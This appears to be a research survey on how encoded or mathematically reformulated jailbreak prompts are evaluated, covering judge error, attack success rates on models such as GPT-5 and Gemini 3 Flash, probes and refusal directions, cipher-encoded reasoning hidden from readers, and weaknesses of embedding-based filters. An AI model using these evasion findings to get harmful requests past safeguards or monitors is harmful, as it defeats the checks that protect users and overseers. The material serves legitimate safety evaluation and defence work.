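A judge that is given the original prompt has information the target model lacks. The purpose of the soil problem is obvious after reading the fern question, but a target model that receives only the soil problem may treat it as an algebra exercise. The judge can therefore give a high intent score to a prompt whose request the target model would not recover.

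### Picking the original from a list

In a multiple-choice test, the judge reads the rewritten prompt and picks the original from a list. In *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts*, Kim, Na and Choi (2025) combined 22 harmful requests with 20 templates to make 440 prompts, each with a request woven into the surrounding text. GPT-4o had to pick the matching request from all 22. It was right for 381 of the 440 prompts (86.59%), compared with 4.5% expected from random guessing.

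The score is high, but the list made the task fairly easy because its 22 requests came from 11 categories of harm, two from each. A judge that could tell only the category would still have been right half the time by guessing. If a share p of the prompts identified their requests completely and the rest revealed only the category, the expected accuracy would be p + (1 − p)/2, which equals 86.59% when p is about 73%. The real errors may have followed another pattern, but the judge can pick the right request even when a prompt doesn't preserve it exactly.

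Surviving keywords make the test even easier, just as they make it easier to match embeddings. Kim and colleagues' prompts were in plain language, so the words of a request could appear in the template even if the template changed what was being requested. GPT-4o had also written the prompts. As Kim and colleagues describe the instructions, the judge was told to pick the closest of the 22 requests and was not given the option of rejecting them all.

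Near misses on the list would help here too. The researcher could also give a second judge only the surviving content words, in alphabetical order, and measure how often it picks the right request. If that judge also scored about 87%, the original result would show little more than that the keywords had survived.

### Grading the answer against the original request

The remaining tests use the target model's answer. The judge receives the answer and the original request, and decides whether the answer fulfills the request. It doesn't have to understand the encoding. If a model sees only the letter-shifted fern question and replies with a watering schedule for ferns, some of the question's meaning must have survived the encoding.

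A harmful answer that fits the original request is evidence that the harm survived, because the target model worked only from the encoded prompt. The evidence is weaker if the answer is general enough to fit many requests. For example, if a question about watering a fern is encoded inside a wrapper about houseplants, the model might advise watering when the soil feels dry without ever decoding the question, and a lenient judge would accept that answer. Grading each answer against other requests as well would expose this. If the advice also passes as an answer to a question about watering a cactus, it shows only that the subject survived.

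*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) uses a similar check to judge answers. One model call takes only the answer and generates the request that its content would satisfy. Another generates five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for a different action, piece of information or outcome. For each decoy, the judge chooses whether the reconstructed request or the decoy asks for the same thing as the original, or chooses neither. The answer counts as a success if the judge chooses the reconstruction in most of the five comparisons. A plain refusal should leave nothing to reconstruct, so it fails immediately.

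Davis and colleagues also show how the share of requests that can be reconstructed, r, limits the true success rate, φ. Suppose that reconstruction fails for at most a share α of the answers that fulfil their requests, and succeeds for at most a share β of those that don't. Then r is at least (1 − α)φ and at most φ + β(1 − φ). Rearranging gives:

> (r − β) / (1 − β) ≤ φ ≤ r / (1 − α)

In tests on human-labelled answers, β averaged 0.01 or less for refusals, while α averaged about 0.40 for substantive answers. With those values and r = 0.30, the true success rate could be from 29% to 50%. The method rarely mistakes a refusal for a success, but it misses many harmful answers that contain too little information about what the person asked.

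### The May 2026 study of mathematical encodings

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, tested whether mathematical notation alone can get a request past a model's refusals, or whether the request has to be rewritten. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and repeated the experiment with the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. GPT-4.1 mini reformulated each request as a problem in set theory, formal logic or quantum mechanics. Three rule-based encodings instead added mathematical formatting and left the words of the request largely readable. GPT-5 Nano graded the answers.

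The average success rates on HarmBench were 46.3% for reformulations, 11.0% for rule-based encodings and 10.0% for unencoded requests. These averages cover different models, because the researchers tried the rule-based encodings on only four of the eight. Averaging the published results for those four models alone makes the contrast larger:

| Form of the request | HarmBench, all models tested | HarmBench, same four models | JailbreakBench, all models tested |
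|---|---|---|---|
| Reformulation | 46.3% | 56.2% | 55.9% |
| Rule-based encoding | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| Unencoded | 10.0% | 8.0% | 7.1% |

Mathematical formatting by itself evidently had little effect. However, the 11.0% isn't evidence about ciphers, because these rule-based encodings kept the request in readable English, unlike a cipher.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita conclude that the depth of the rewriting is decisive, but they accept that the two groups also differed in length, complexity and formatting. The wrappers gave different instructions as well. A fairer comparison would put the unencoded request and each encoding in the same wrapper. They also argue that the harmful intent can't be recovered from a reformulation without solving the problem, but their printed examples define the symbols in English phrases taken from the request, so a reader can see what those problems are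 about without doing any mathematics.

The GPT-5 models were more resistant than most of the others. Depending on the reformulation, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 13% to 32% of the HarmBench requests and GPT-5 Mini to 15% to 31%, compared with 50% to 60% for the older GPT-4o mini. On JailbreakBench, the two GPT-5 models had higher rates, at 25% to 57%. Part of GPT-5's resistance came from a filter that blocked some requests before they reached the model. Newer models weren't always safer. Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers to 59% to 67% of the HarmBench reformulations.

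Small differences in these results mean little. When the researchers repeated the encoded prompt, the success rate changed by no more than five points in 86% of their comparisons, but one rate for Llama-3-8B rose from 6.9% to 20.1%. That increase is far larger than the one-point difference between the overall averages for rule-based encodings and unencoded requests.

Newer models can still give harmful answers to cipher-encoded requests. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5, but these examples don't provide a rate to compare with the HarmBench results.

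### How often judges are wrong

An attack success rate inherits the judge's mistakes. Precision is the share of answers the judge calls harmful that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that it finds. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both for four judges on 596 answers that people had labelled. The number of answers that each judge would call harmful follows from these figures, since about 45% of the answers were harmful:

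| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

The last three are small general-purpose models, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so better judges should be more accurate. But all four assessed the same answers, and a reader who saw only the reported rates might think they came from four different attacks.

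Gao also added a polite refusal sentence in front of answers that the judges had correctly called harmful, without changing the harmful text. The three general-purpose models changed their verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases, and the trained classifier in 0.4%. This could affect verdicts on answers to encoded prompts, since a target model may give a warning or a page of mathematics before the harmful part.

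Judges also differ in what they count as success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods, using the same underlying model for the five that needed one. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, agreed best with human labels, at 92.3% on one dataset and 95.2% on the other. JailbreakBench's judge agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the second dataset, but a judge that marked every answer as a failure would have agreed on 78%, because only 73 of the dataset's 330 answers were labelled successes. More than a third of the answers that JailbreakBench's judge called successful were failures according to the human labels.

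On newer models, missing successful attacks may be a larger problem than wrongly flagging harmless answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared an automated system of three judges with human labels on 600 answers. The system wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the successful attacks, including 33% of those in biology.

If a judge's precision and recall are known, a researcher can estimate the true success rate as:

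> reported rate × precision / recall

For the trained classifier in Gao's test, this correction gives 53% × 0.84 / 0.97, or about 46%, close to the true share. It works only if the judge makes similar errors on the new answers, and precision also changes with how common harmful answers are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how judges perform when the attack, target model or data change, and Gao cites it as evidence that their accuracy falls. A judge validated on ordinary prose therefore needs to be checked again on answers to mathematics problems.

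The choice of judge can affect the attack itself as well as its score. In Davis and colleagues' experiments, a simple yes-or-no judge reported success rates from 6% to 88% for one attack, depending on the judging model. The judging model also guided the attack as it ran, so the three runs produced different answers, and the 82-point gap can't be attributed to grading alone. With the reconstruction method, the range was 36% to 48%.

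Judge error is probably too small to explain the whole main result for mathematical encodings, but Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita had no human labels to check their judge, GPT-5 Nano, against. If GPT-5 Nano wrongly labelled long mathematical answers as harmful more often than other answers, it would exaggerate the difference between reformulations and the rest.

### What a refusal or failed decoding leaves open

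A harmful answer is more informative than a refusal. An answer correctly judged harmful shows that at least one model could recover the harmful request, or enough of it, from the encoded prompt. A refusal could mean that the model decoded the request and refused it as harmful, that it refuses all encoded text, or that a filter stopped the prompt first. Claude Opus 4.7's refusals in *Relay-Bench* concerned reasoning problems, so they weren't evidence for or against the presence of harmful content.

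Whether decoding fails depends on the model. Vicuna-13B gave harmful answers to 21.4% of the quantum-mechanics reformulations, compared with 22.0% of the unencoded requests. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita think it often couldn't follow the mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers to 59.1% of the same reformulations. The prompts were equally harmful when given to either model, but a judge looking only at Vicuna's answers would have underestimated the harm they could cause.

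Researchers can separate some of these cases by recording more than success or failure, including whether a filter blocked the prompt, whether the model refused, whether it answered a different question, and whether it restated the request correctly in a separate test. They can also test harmless requests in the same encoding to see how much of the refusal is a reaction to the encoding itself. Even if every model tested failed to decode the prompt, a later one might succeed, so the safest conclusion is that these models didn't give a harmful answer under these conditions.

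### How much quality an answer loses

A model may recover a request and still answer it badly. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study done at Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose under attack. They applied 28 attacks, 19 of them ciphers, to harmless multiple-choice biology questions. These questions have known answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy without asking a judge to rate harmful text. They tried ten ways of prompting for each attack and kept the best result, to imitate a determined attacker.

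Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Claude Opus 4.6, using its maximum amount of reasoning, lost 7.7% (7.1 points). The gap seems to come largely from decoding. In three models' answers to one set of questions, success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku could not.

Accuracy fell more on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all models, the average loss was 21.8% on the set that depended most on reasoning and 12.0% on the set that depended on it least. Longer attacks also tended to reduce accuracy more. A small loss on single questions doesn't guarantee a small loss on a longer project. In a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a multi-step task, a selection of the attacks reduced performance by 40% on average.

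Multiple-choice questions understate the damage, because a model that couldn't read the prompt at all would still get about 25% of four-option questions right by guessing. If its normal accuracy were 80%, it would lose only 69% of that accuracy. Zhu, Wang and colleagues also tested only Claude models and assumed that losses on harmless biology questions carry over to harmful requests. Most of their attacks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so these results describe how useful an answer would be if the attack got through.

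The results may not apply to reformulations, because none of the 28 attacks needed a language model to rewrite the question. Zhu, Wang and colleagues report that Nikolić and colleagues (2025) found losses of over 90% for attacks that rephrase a request with a language model. Those tests used older target models, which may explain some of the difference. Rephrasing can also change the question, so that even a perfect answer to the new question would be wrong for the original.

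Researchers could therefore also test reformulations by having the same language model turn harmless questions with known answers into mathematics problems, then comparing accuracy before and after. A large fall would mean that the reformulation had changed the questions, made them too hard to interpret, or both. Asking people to solve a sample of the problems could help distinguish these explanations.

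### Matching the test to the question

The tests in this table can disagree about the same encoded prompt because they ask different things:

| Test | Question it answers | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the target model to restate the request | Can this model recover the request when told to? | Refusals and lucky guesses |
| Judge the original and encoded prompts side by side | Do the two texts ask for the same thing? | A lenient judge, or one that relies on having seen the original |
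| Pick the original from a list | Can the encoded prompt be matched to its request among these candidates? | Surviving keywords and easy alternatives |
| Grade the answer against the original request | Did this model provide the harmful content that the request asked for? | Judge error and answers that fit many requests |
| Reconstruct the request from the answer | Is the answer specific to this request? | Harmful answers that reveal too little of the request |
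| Encode questions with known answers | How much accuracy does the model keep? | Guessing, and differences between harmless and harmful tasks |

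## What the target model's own internal representations show

Restatement tests and judged answers depend on what a target model writes. Researchers who can run the model can also examine the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Bethany and colleagues' claim that mathematical encoding changes how target models understand a request concerns those internal numbers, but they took their measurements from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a separate embedding model.

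### Why a separate encoder can't stand in for the target model

The encoder and the target model learned different tasks. Contrastive training taught the encoder to place paired texts close together, while a target model first learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text and then to follow instructions. The target model is also much larger. Llama-3.1-8B, which is small for a target model, has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers, while the encoder has six layers and uses 384 numbers per token.

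For ciphers, the ability to decode matters most. Some target models can decode some ciphers almost perfectly, but the encoder's training does not reward decoding. Maskey and colleagues conclude that models decode only the kinds of cipher that occur in their training text. The encoder trained on different text, so its score is a poor guide to which ciphers a target model has learned.

A target model can also decode a prompt gradually, by writing out the steps, while the encoder has to produce its embedding in one pass. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that when GPT-4 had to decode letter-shift ciphers without writing out steps, its accuracy was zero at most of the 25 possible shifts, but its average accuracy rose to 32% when the prompt demonstrated the steps. Newer models can probably decode more without writing anything down, but the result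 shows that a model may recover a request only after it has finished reading the prompt.

### Hidden states, probes and harmfulness directions

Like the encoder, a target model updates each token's vector layer by layer, but it uses only that token and the ones before it. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. A prompt has a hidden state for every token at every layer, rather than a single internal representation. Researchers often use the last token's hidden state, because only that token can draw on the whole prompt.

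A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states to predict a property of the prompt, such as whether it is harmful. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Training the probe does not change the model.

A harmfulness direction is simpler still. The researcher averages the hidden states of many harmful prompts, does the same for harmless ones, and subtracts the second average from the first. Projecting a new prompt's hidden state h onto this direction d gives a score:

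> d = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)
>
> score = (h · d) / |d|

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, −1) for harmless ones. Then d = (4, 3), which has length 5. A new prompt at (3, 2) scores (12 + 6) / 5 = 3.6. The two averages score 5.2 and 0.2, so the new prompt is about two-thirds of the way from harmless to harmful.

A hidden state of (0, 6) would also score 3.6, although it is far from the first prompt and both averages, because the projection discards everything at right angles to d. This is a particular risk with encoded prompts, whose hidden states may be unlike any used to find the direction. The direction can also include accidental differences. If the harmful prompts were longer than the harmless ones, part of d would represent length.

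### Comparing equivalent inputs layer by layer

Harmless computer code is useful for studying hidden states because some changes to its form don't affect what it does. In *TOKDRIFT*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) changed how Java and Python programs split into tokens by changing the naming style of variables or adding spaces that the programming language ignores. For each affected piece of code, they calculated the cosine similarity between the last token's hidden states before and after the change, at every layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

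The similarity was almost 0 at the input layer, rose and usually levelled off in the middle layers, and fell at the last layer. A reasonable explanation is that the earliest layers mostly reflect which tokens the model received, while the last layers mostly reflect which token it will produce next. If so, the middle layers are the best place to look for shared meaning.

The two exceptions were changes that put a space inside an empty pair of parentheses or between a closing parenthesis and a full stop. For these, similarity stayed low even in the middle layers. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the model treats the spaced and unspaced versions as different in meaning. In public code, each spaced form appears about once for every thousand occurrences of the usual form.

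The model's performance only partly supports that interpretation. Its accuracy on the Java tasks was 70.41% both with and without the space before the full stop, though gains and losses on individual programs could have cancelled out. Hidden states can evidently have low similarity without an overall loss of performance, so low similarity doesn't prove that the model has missed the meaning, even when it is measured inside the target model.

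Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, added a baseline because they consider absolute similarity hard to interpret in spaces with so many dimensions. In each layer of four models, they measured the similarity between 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations, then subtracted the average similarity of pairs that weren't translations. The translations were more similar than the baseline, most clearly in the middle layers.

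They also compared sums written in digits with sums written in words. "5+3" was close to "five plus three", but this could simply mean that the model gives "5" and "five" similar vectors. "5+3" was also closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with a different value, which is better evidence of shared meaning because the two have only "plus" in common. However, writing digits as words changes a prompt's form less than a cipher does, and both digits and words are common in training data.

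Baselines vary between target models, as they do between sentence encoders. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average cosine of around 0.2 between the last hidden states of different prompts in a Llama and a Mistral model, and around 0.8 in a Pythia model. A raw cosine of 0.7 between an original prompt and its encoded version would be high for the Llama and Mistral models but below average for the Pythia model.

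The similarity score also depends on which tokens are compared. *LinguaMap* (2026) describes averaging the hidden states of all the tokens in a prompt, then comparing the averages for two languages at each layer. Averaging allows comparison between versions with different numbers of tokens, but *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it gave a cosine of about 1.000 for almost any two words, including random pairs, because one token near the start had an enormous vector.

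For example, suppose two prompts each begin with a token at (100, 0), followed by five tokens at (0, 1) in the first prompt and (0, −1) in the second. The sums are (100, 5) and (100, −5), and their cosine is 0.995, even though the tokens that differ point in opposite directions. Without the first token, the cosine would be −1.

The same study used a method that could test whether an encoder is a reasonable substitute for a target model. For each prompt, a researcher lists the nearest neighbours in both spaces and counts how many appear on both lists. This works even when the vectors differ in length, such as an embedding with 384 numbers and a hidden state with 4,096, which can't be compared directly by cosine similarity. With 120 original prompts, 120 encoded ones and lists of ten, unrelated spaces would share about 4% of neighbours by chance. If the spaces were alike only in separating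 original prompts from encoded ones, they would share about 8%. Only a much higher overlap would suggest that the encoder and the target model group individual requests in similar ways.

### Encoded prompts inside the model

No published study seems to have made the equivalent comparison for encoded prompts, which would measure the cosine similarity between the hidden states of each original and its encoded version at every layer, with mismatched pairs as the baseline. Researchers have come close in two ways.

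*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) measured projections instead of cosines. Frank found directions in three open models that separated sensitive or harmful prompts from matched controls, then presented the prompts in a substitution cipher that the models had to learn from examples. The projections onto these directions fell sharply in all three models, but in one they rose again in later layers.

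Frank says the later signal doesn't establish that the model decoded the request after the point at which it would normally have begun to refuse, because the signal could also come from the way the model processes ciphers in general. The main experiment also covers only one kind of cipher. Still, the score changes enough across layers that a researcher who measured only an early one might conclude that the harmful content was gone.

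Fang and Marks (2025) found clearer evidence of plain meaning behind a cipher in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in a letter-shift cipher, then gave it 50 harmless questions, such as one about the capital of the state where a famous person was born. They then applied the logit lens, which passes a hidden state from an intermediate layer through the model's final output step to show which token it most resembles.

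Without the key, the method often showed the English word that the model was about to write in cipher, mainly in the intermediate and later layers. A second language model, also without the key, could turn the resulting word lists into readable paragraphs, which matched the original reasoning much better than paragraphs from unrelated questions did.

However, the experiment studied text that the model wrote, not encoded prompts that it read. Fang and Marks also had to train the model to use the cipher, because none of the open models they tried could reason in it without training. They warn that this light training may have left the model's English representations largely in place. A model given a prompt in an unfamiliar cipher may not represent the text in English internally.

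### Recognising harm and refusing

Early work on harmfulness directions tested whether successful attacks make the model represent a request as less harmful. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied four models that are now old. To find the harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT turn each harmful question into a harmless one while keeping most of its words, which reduced accidental differences between the harmful and harmless sets.

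Most of the successful attacks lowered the harm reading at the end of the instruction. But the attacks that lowered it most weren't the most successful ones, and one attack with a 97% success rate on a Qwen model lowered it relatively little. Ball and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They also left out two common encodings, a letter-shift cipher and a binary-to-text encoding, so the study provides little evidence about ciphers.

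A model could also recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made models refuse harmless instructions by adding one vector, the refusal direction, to their hidden states. With the vector added, a model declined to describe the health benefits of yoga because the information "can be dangerous". The experiment showed only that the direction controls refusal, although researchers often treated it as a measure of harmfulness.

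Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that the chat format adds. Their four groups of prompts included harmful ones that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. The hidden states at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the end of the whole prompt grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

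This makes the 2024 result harder to interpret. Ball and colleagues mainly measured at the marker that ends the instruction, so the lower scores may have reflected weaker refusal as well as weaker recognition of harm. Aware of this problem, they repeated the analysis with an average over all the instruction's tokens. The conclusions were similar, but the effects were mostly smaller.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the two directions by asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" when asked whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

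In an online discussion of the study, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't a true refusal, because a model that refused would decline to answer the question. Zhao and colleagues replied that they count "No" as a refusal word in this test, and that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by producing such words. If so, it might have produced "No" without any judgement about harm. This weakens the claim that the model still judged the instruction harmless, but the two directions had opposite effects, so they can't be the same.

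For some attacks, the refusal reading fell while the harm reading stayed high, so the model seems to have registered the harm without refusing. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, and describes a training method that links them so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal. A harmful answer to an encoded prompt therefore has at least two possible internal explanations that a sentence encoder can't distinguish. The model may have missed the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and failed to act on it.

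### Separating a prompt's goal from its framing

Cosine similarity between two whole hidden states has the same weakness as cosine similarity between two embeddings, because it reflects both what a prompt asks for and how it asks. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to split a hidden state into a goal vector and a framing vector.

GPT-4.1 first wrote prompts with the same goal in different framings, and prompts with different goals in the same framing. This produced 6,269 prompts and more than 86,000 matched pairs of each type. Training pulled the goal vectors together when two prompts shared a goal, and the framing vectors together when they shared a framing. A penalty discouraged overlap between each prompt's goal and framing vectors. Another part of the network had to rebuild the original hidden state from both vectors, which stopped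 the training from discarding information.

The separation was only partial. The table shows how much of the variation in each vector the prompts' goals and framings explained:

| Model | Goal vector: explained by goal | Goal vector: explained by framing | Framing vector: explained by goal | Framing vector: explained by framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 37% | 18% | 18% | 22% |
| Vicuna-7B | 37% | 17% | 19% | 26% |
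| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 18% | 20% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 37% | 12% | 19% | 23% |

The goal vectors depended more on goals than on framings, but the framing vector for Llama-3-8B was almost as closely related to the goal as to the framing. Farzam and colleagues didn't aim for complete separation, because some framings only make sense with certain goals. In the second half of the network, the only part they examined, the two signals peaked at different layers.

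A method like this comes closer than ordinary cosine similarity to testing whether meaning is preserved. For the fern question and the word problem about soil moisture, it would ideally give similar goal vectors and very different framing vectors. But all the training prompts were in readable language. Extending the method to mathematics problems or ciphers would require matched pairs in those forms, and it could work on a cipher only if the model had decoded the request by the layer under study.

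### Probes that learn the form of an attack

High accuracy on prompts like those it was trained on can make a probe look more informative than it is. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for harmful prompts were more than 98% accurate on new examples from their training datasets. On other datasets, accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, in some cases almost to zero. Random guessing between two equally common classes would be about 50% accurate, so a probe with near-zero accuracy has probably learned a surface pattern that goes with the opposite label in the new data.

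Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found a similar problem across kinds of attack. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict from the prompt's hidden state whether an attack would succeed. On attack methods they had seen in training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time for all five models and more than 80% for three.

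The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and often below the 50% expected from guessing. Results were better for a Mistral model without safety training. These probes predicted whether an attack would succeed, not whether a prompt was harmful, so their failure doesn't show that harmfulness directions fail in the same way. Their failure still makes it risky to apply a probe trained on plain-language attacks to ciphers.

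*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that internal harm readings fall when a request is worded more softly, even if its intent stays the same. A low reading for an encoded prompt is therefore weak evidence that encoding removed the harmful request.

### Controls and causal tests

Internal measurements can help distinguish between identical outputs that have different causes. If a model refuses an encoded prompt, its hidden states may indicate whether it detected the harmful content or reacted only to the strange format. These measurements vary between target models, as does the ability to recover the prompt's original meaning.

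Interpreting these scores requires a baseline of harmless prompts in the same encoding. Suppose plain harmful requests score 5.2 on a harmfulness direction, plain harmless ones 0.2, encoded harmful ones 2.0, and encoded harmless ones 1.8. Encoding alone raises the score of harmless requests by 1.6, which would account for nearly all of the 1.8-point difference between encoded harmful and plain harmless requests. Without the baseline, that difference could be mistaken for the survival of more than a third of the harm signal.

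Probes need a further control, because a hidden state contains so many numbers that a classifier can often fit meaningless labels. Frank notes that probes for politically sensitive content can reach 100% accuracy, but so can probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. When tested on a category of content missing from the training data, the real probes were still 91% to 100% accurate, while the shuffled ones fell to chance. For encoded prompts, the equivalent would be to leave a whole encoding and a whole category of request out of training.

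Even a reliable probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. They also need to make an arbitrary change of the same size for comparison. Ball and colleagues subtracted vectors associated with particular attacks from the hidden states of prompts that had previously succeeded. The success rate fell from 100% to below 15% on average. Subtracting a random vector of the same length also reduced it, to between 57% and 71%, sometimes because the answers became garbled.

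An internal signal may also change while the model's behaviour stays almost the same. Frank found interventions that weakened the signal leading to refusal but barely changed how often the model refused. The outcome measure therefore has to include the model's actual answers.

Wu and colleagues intervened in this way, using English words to change hidden states while the model was processing other languages or kinds of input, and its output changed in the expected direction. A similar test could show whether a model has recovered an encoded request. A researcher could encode "How often should I water a fern?" and "How often should I water a cactus?" with the same cipher, then copy hidden states from the fern run into the cactus run at one layer. If the model then gave advice about ferns, the copied states must have carried that part of the request. Copying states from the plain fern question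 instead would test whether the model can use its representations of the plain and encoded versions interchangeably.

Such tests require access to the model's internals. Outside researchers can run them on open models, but not on GPT-4o or most other commercial models used in studies of encoded prompts.

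## Using embeddings in defences against encoded prompts

Researchers can measure the similarity between an original prompt and its encoded version because they have both texts, but defenders have only the prompt they receive and usually can't tell whether a plainer version ever existed. The defence therefore has to compare the prompt with examples its developers collected beforehand, or reconstruct the request and screen the reconstruction.

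### Matching prompts to known attacks

The simplest embedding filter searches for nearest neighbours. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes the usual steps:

1. Collect known attack prompts, embed them all with one encoder, and store the embeddings in a database.
2. Embed each incoming prompt with the same encoder and compute its cosine similarity to the stored prompts.
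3. Flag the prompt if the similarity exceeds a threshold, which has to suit the particular encoder.
4. Add new attacks to the database as they appear.

The last step needs no retraining, so an operator can respond quickly to a new attack. The same paper lists detection across languages as an advantage, but this depends on the encoder. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) demonstrates the method with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which had little training in placing a German sentence near its English translation.

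A more general weakness is that, with encoded prompts, this kind of matching mainly detects wrappers already in the database. Suppose a filter is meant to block questions about ferns and has a similarity threshold of 0.8. If its database holds the plain fern question, the filter will miss the wrapped one, which scored only 0.27 in the earlier calculation. If it holds the wrapped fern question, the filter will catch further copies but also block the wrapped question about trains, which scored 0.92. Such matching is useful when attackers reuse wrappers, but it also blocks harmless prompts in a similar form.

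*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) added a second check. The first check scores a prompt by its similarity to the three closest entries in the database. If the score is too low to flag the prompt, a language model compares the prompt with summaries of attack strategies from research papers. With one of the three target models, the two checks together flagged 93.1% of attack prompts, compared with 67.6% for Meta's Llama Guard 4. They also flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, and took an average of 6.8 seconds per prompt.

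The system caught 98.1% of harmful requests in a common binary-to-text encoding. However, the harmless test prompts were ordinary instructions, some rewritten as role-play, so the result doesn't show whether the system recognised harmful content or would have flagged any text in that encoding.

Chang and colleagues' system also adds examples to its database automatically. When a prompt passes the input check but a later check flags the model's answer, the system stores the prompt. In a test that began with an empty database, the detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts. Detection approached 100% for attacks that reuse a fixed template, but was much weaker for those that rewrite the prompt each time. Attacks reformulated by a language model resemble the second group, since each request produces a new problem.

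The feedback also depends on the answer check. In a test on prompts that had led to unsafe answers, the answer check caught only 15.9% of the prompts that the input check had missed, so most of the missed prompts would never have entered the database. People can also manipulate embedding filters, so low similarity to known attacks doesn't prove that a prompt is harmless.

### Training a classifier on embeddings

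Nearest-neighbour matching weights every dimension of the embedding equally, while a classifier can learn which dimensions help separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Logistic regression, a common type of classifier, takes a weighted sum of the embedding's dimensions and converts it into a probability, as the simplest probes do with hidden states.

Suppose that a filter has to flag questions about watering but not about repotting. In a made-up encoder, the first number in an embedding depends on the plant and the second on the task:

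| Question | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Watering a fern (known) | (2, 1) |
| Repotting a cactus (known) | (−2, −1) |
| Watering a cactus (new) | (−2, 1) |

The new question has a cosine of 0.6 with the one about repotting a cactus and −0.6 with the one about watering a fern, so nearest-neighbour matching would let it through. A classifier with enough labelled examples could learn to ignore which plant a question mentions. If it gave the first number a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 3, the new question's total would be 3, for a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or 0.95. The repotting question would get 0.05.

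In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) trained seven classifiers on embeddings of 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless prompts. The embeddings came from BGE-small, which represents each text as 384 numbers. One classifier, a nearest-neighbour method that used the five closest training prompts, found 86.0% of the harmful test prompts, compared with 94.7% for logistic regression and 95.9% for the best classifier.

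The published precision figures imply that the nearest-neighbour method raised fewer false alarms, flagging about 4% of harmless prompts against 6% for the best classifier. Those figures are hard to trust, though, because Ahmed and colleagues also report that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027. At their default threshold of 0.25, the method would therefore have raised no false alarms.

The choice of data may also have made the task too easy. All the harmless prompts, in training and testing, came from one dataset, while the harmful training prompts came from another. Fan and colleagues found that embeddings can reflect the source of a text more strongly than its topic, so the classifiers could have learned partly to recognise the style of the harmless dataset. Testing them on harmless mathematics, code and everyday messages from other sources would show how much this matters.

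This design is fast enough to screen every prompt. Computing the embedding took about 35 milliseconds, and the fastest classifiers added only two or three. A check that takes several seconds may be practical only for a few prompts.

At its default threshold, the best classifier flagged none of 60 prompts that put a harmful request inside a harmless-looking structure. Ahmed and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.03 caught all 60, but also that most of these prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, too low to be flagged at 0.03. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the proposed threshold needs another test.

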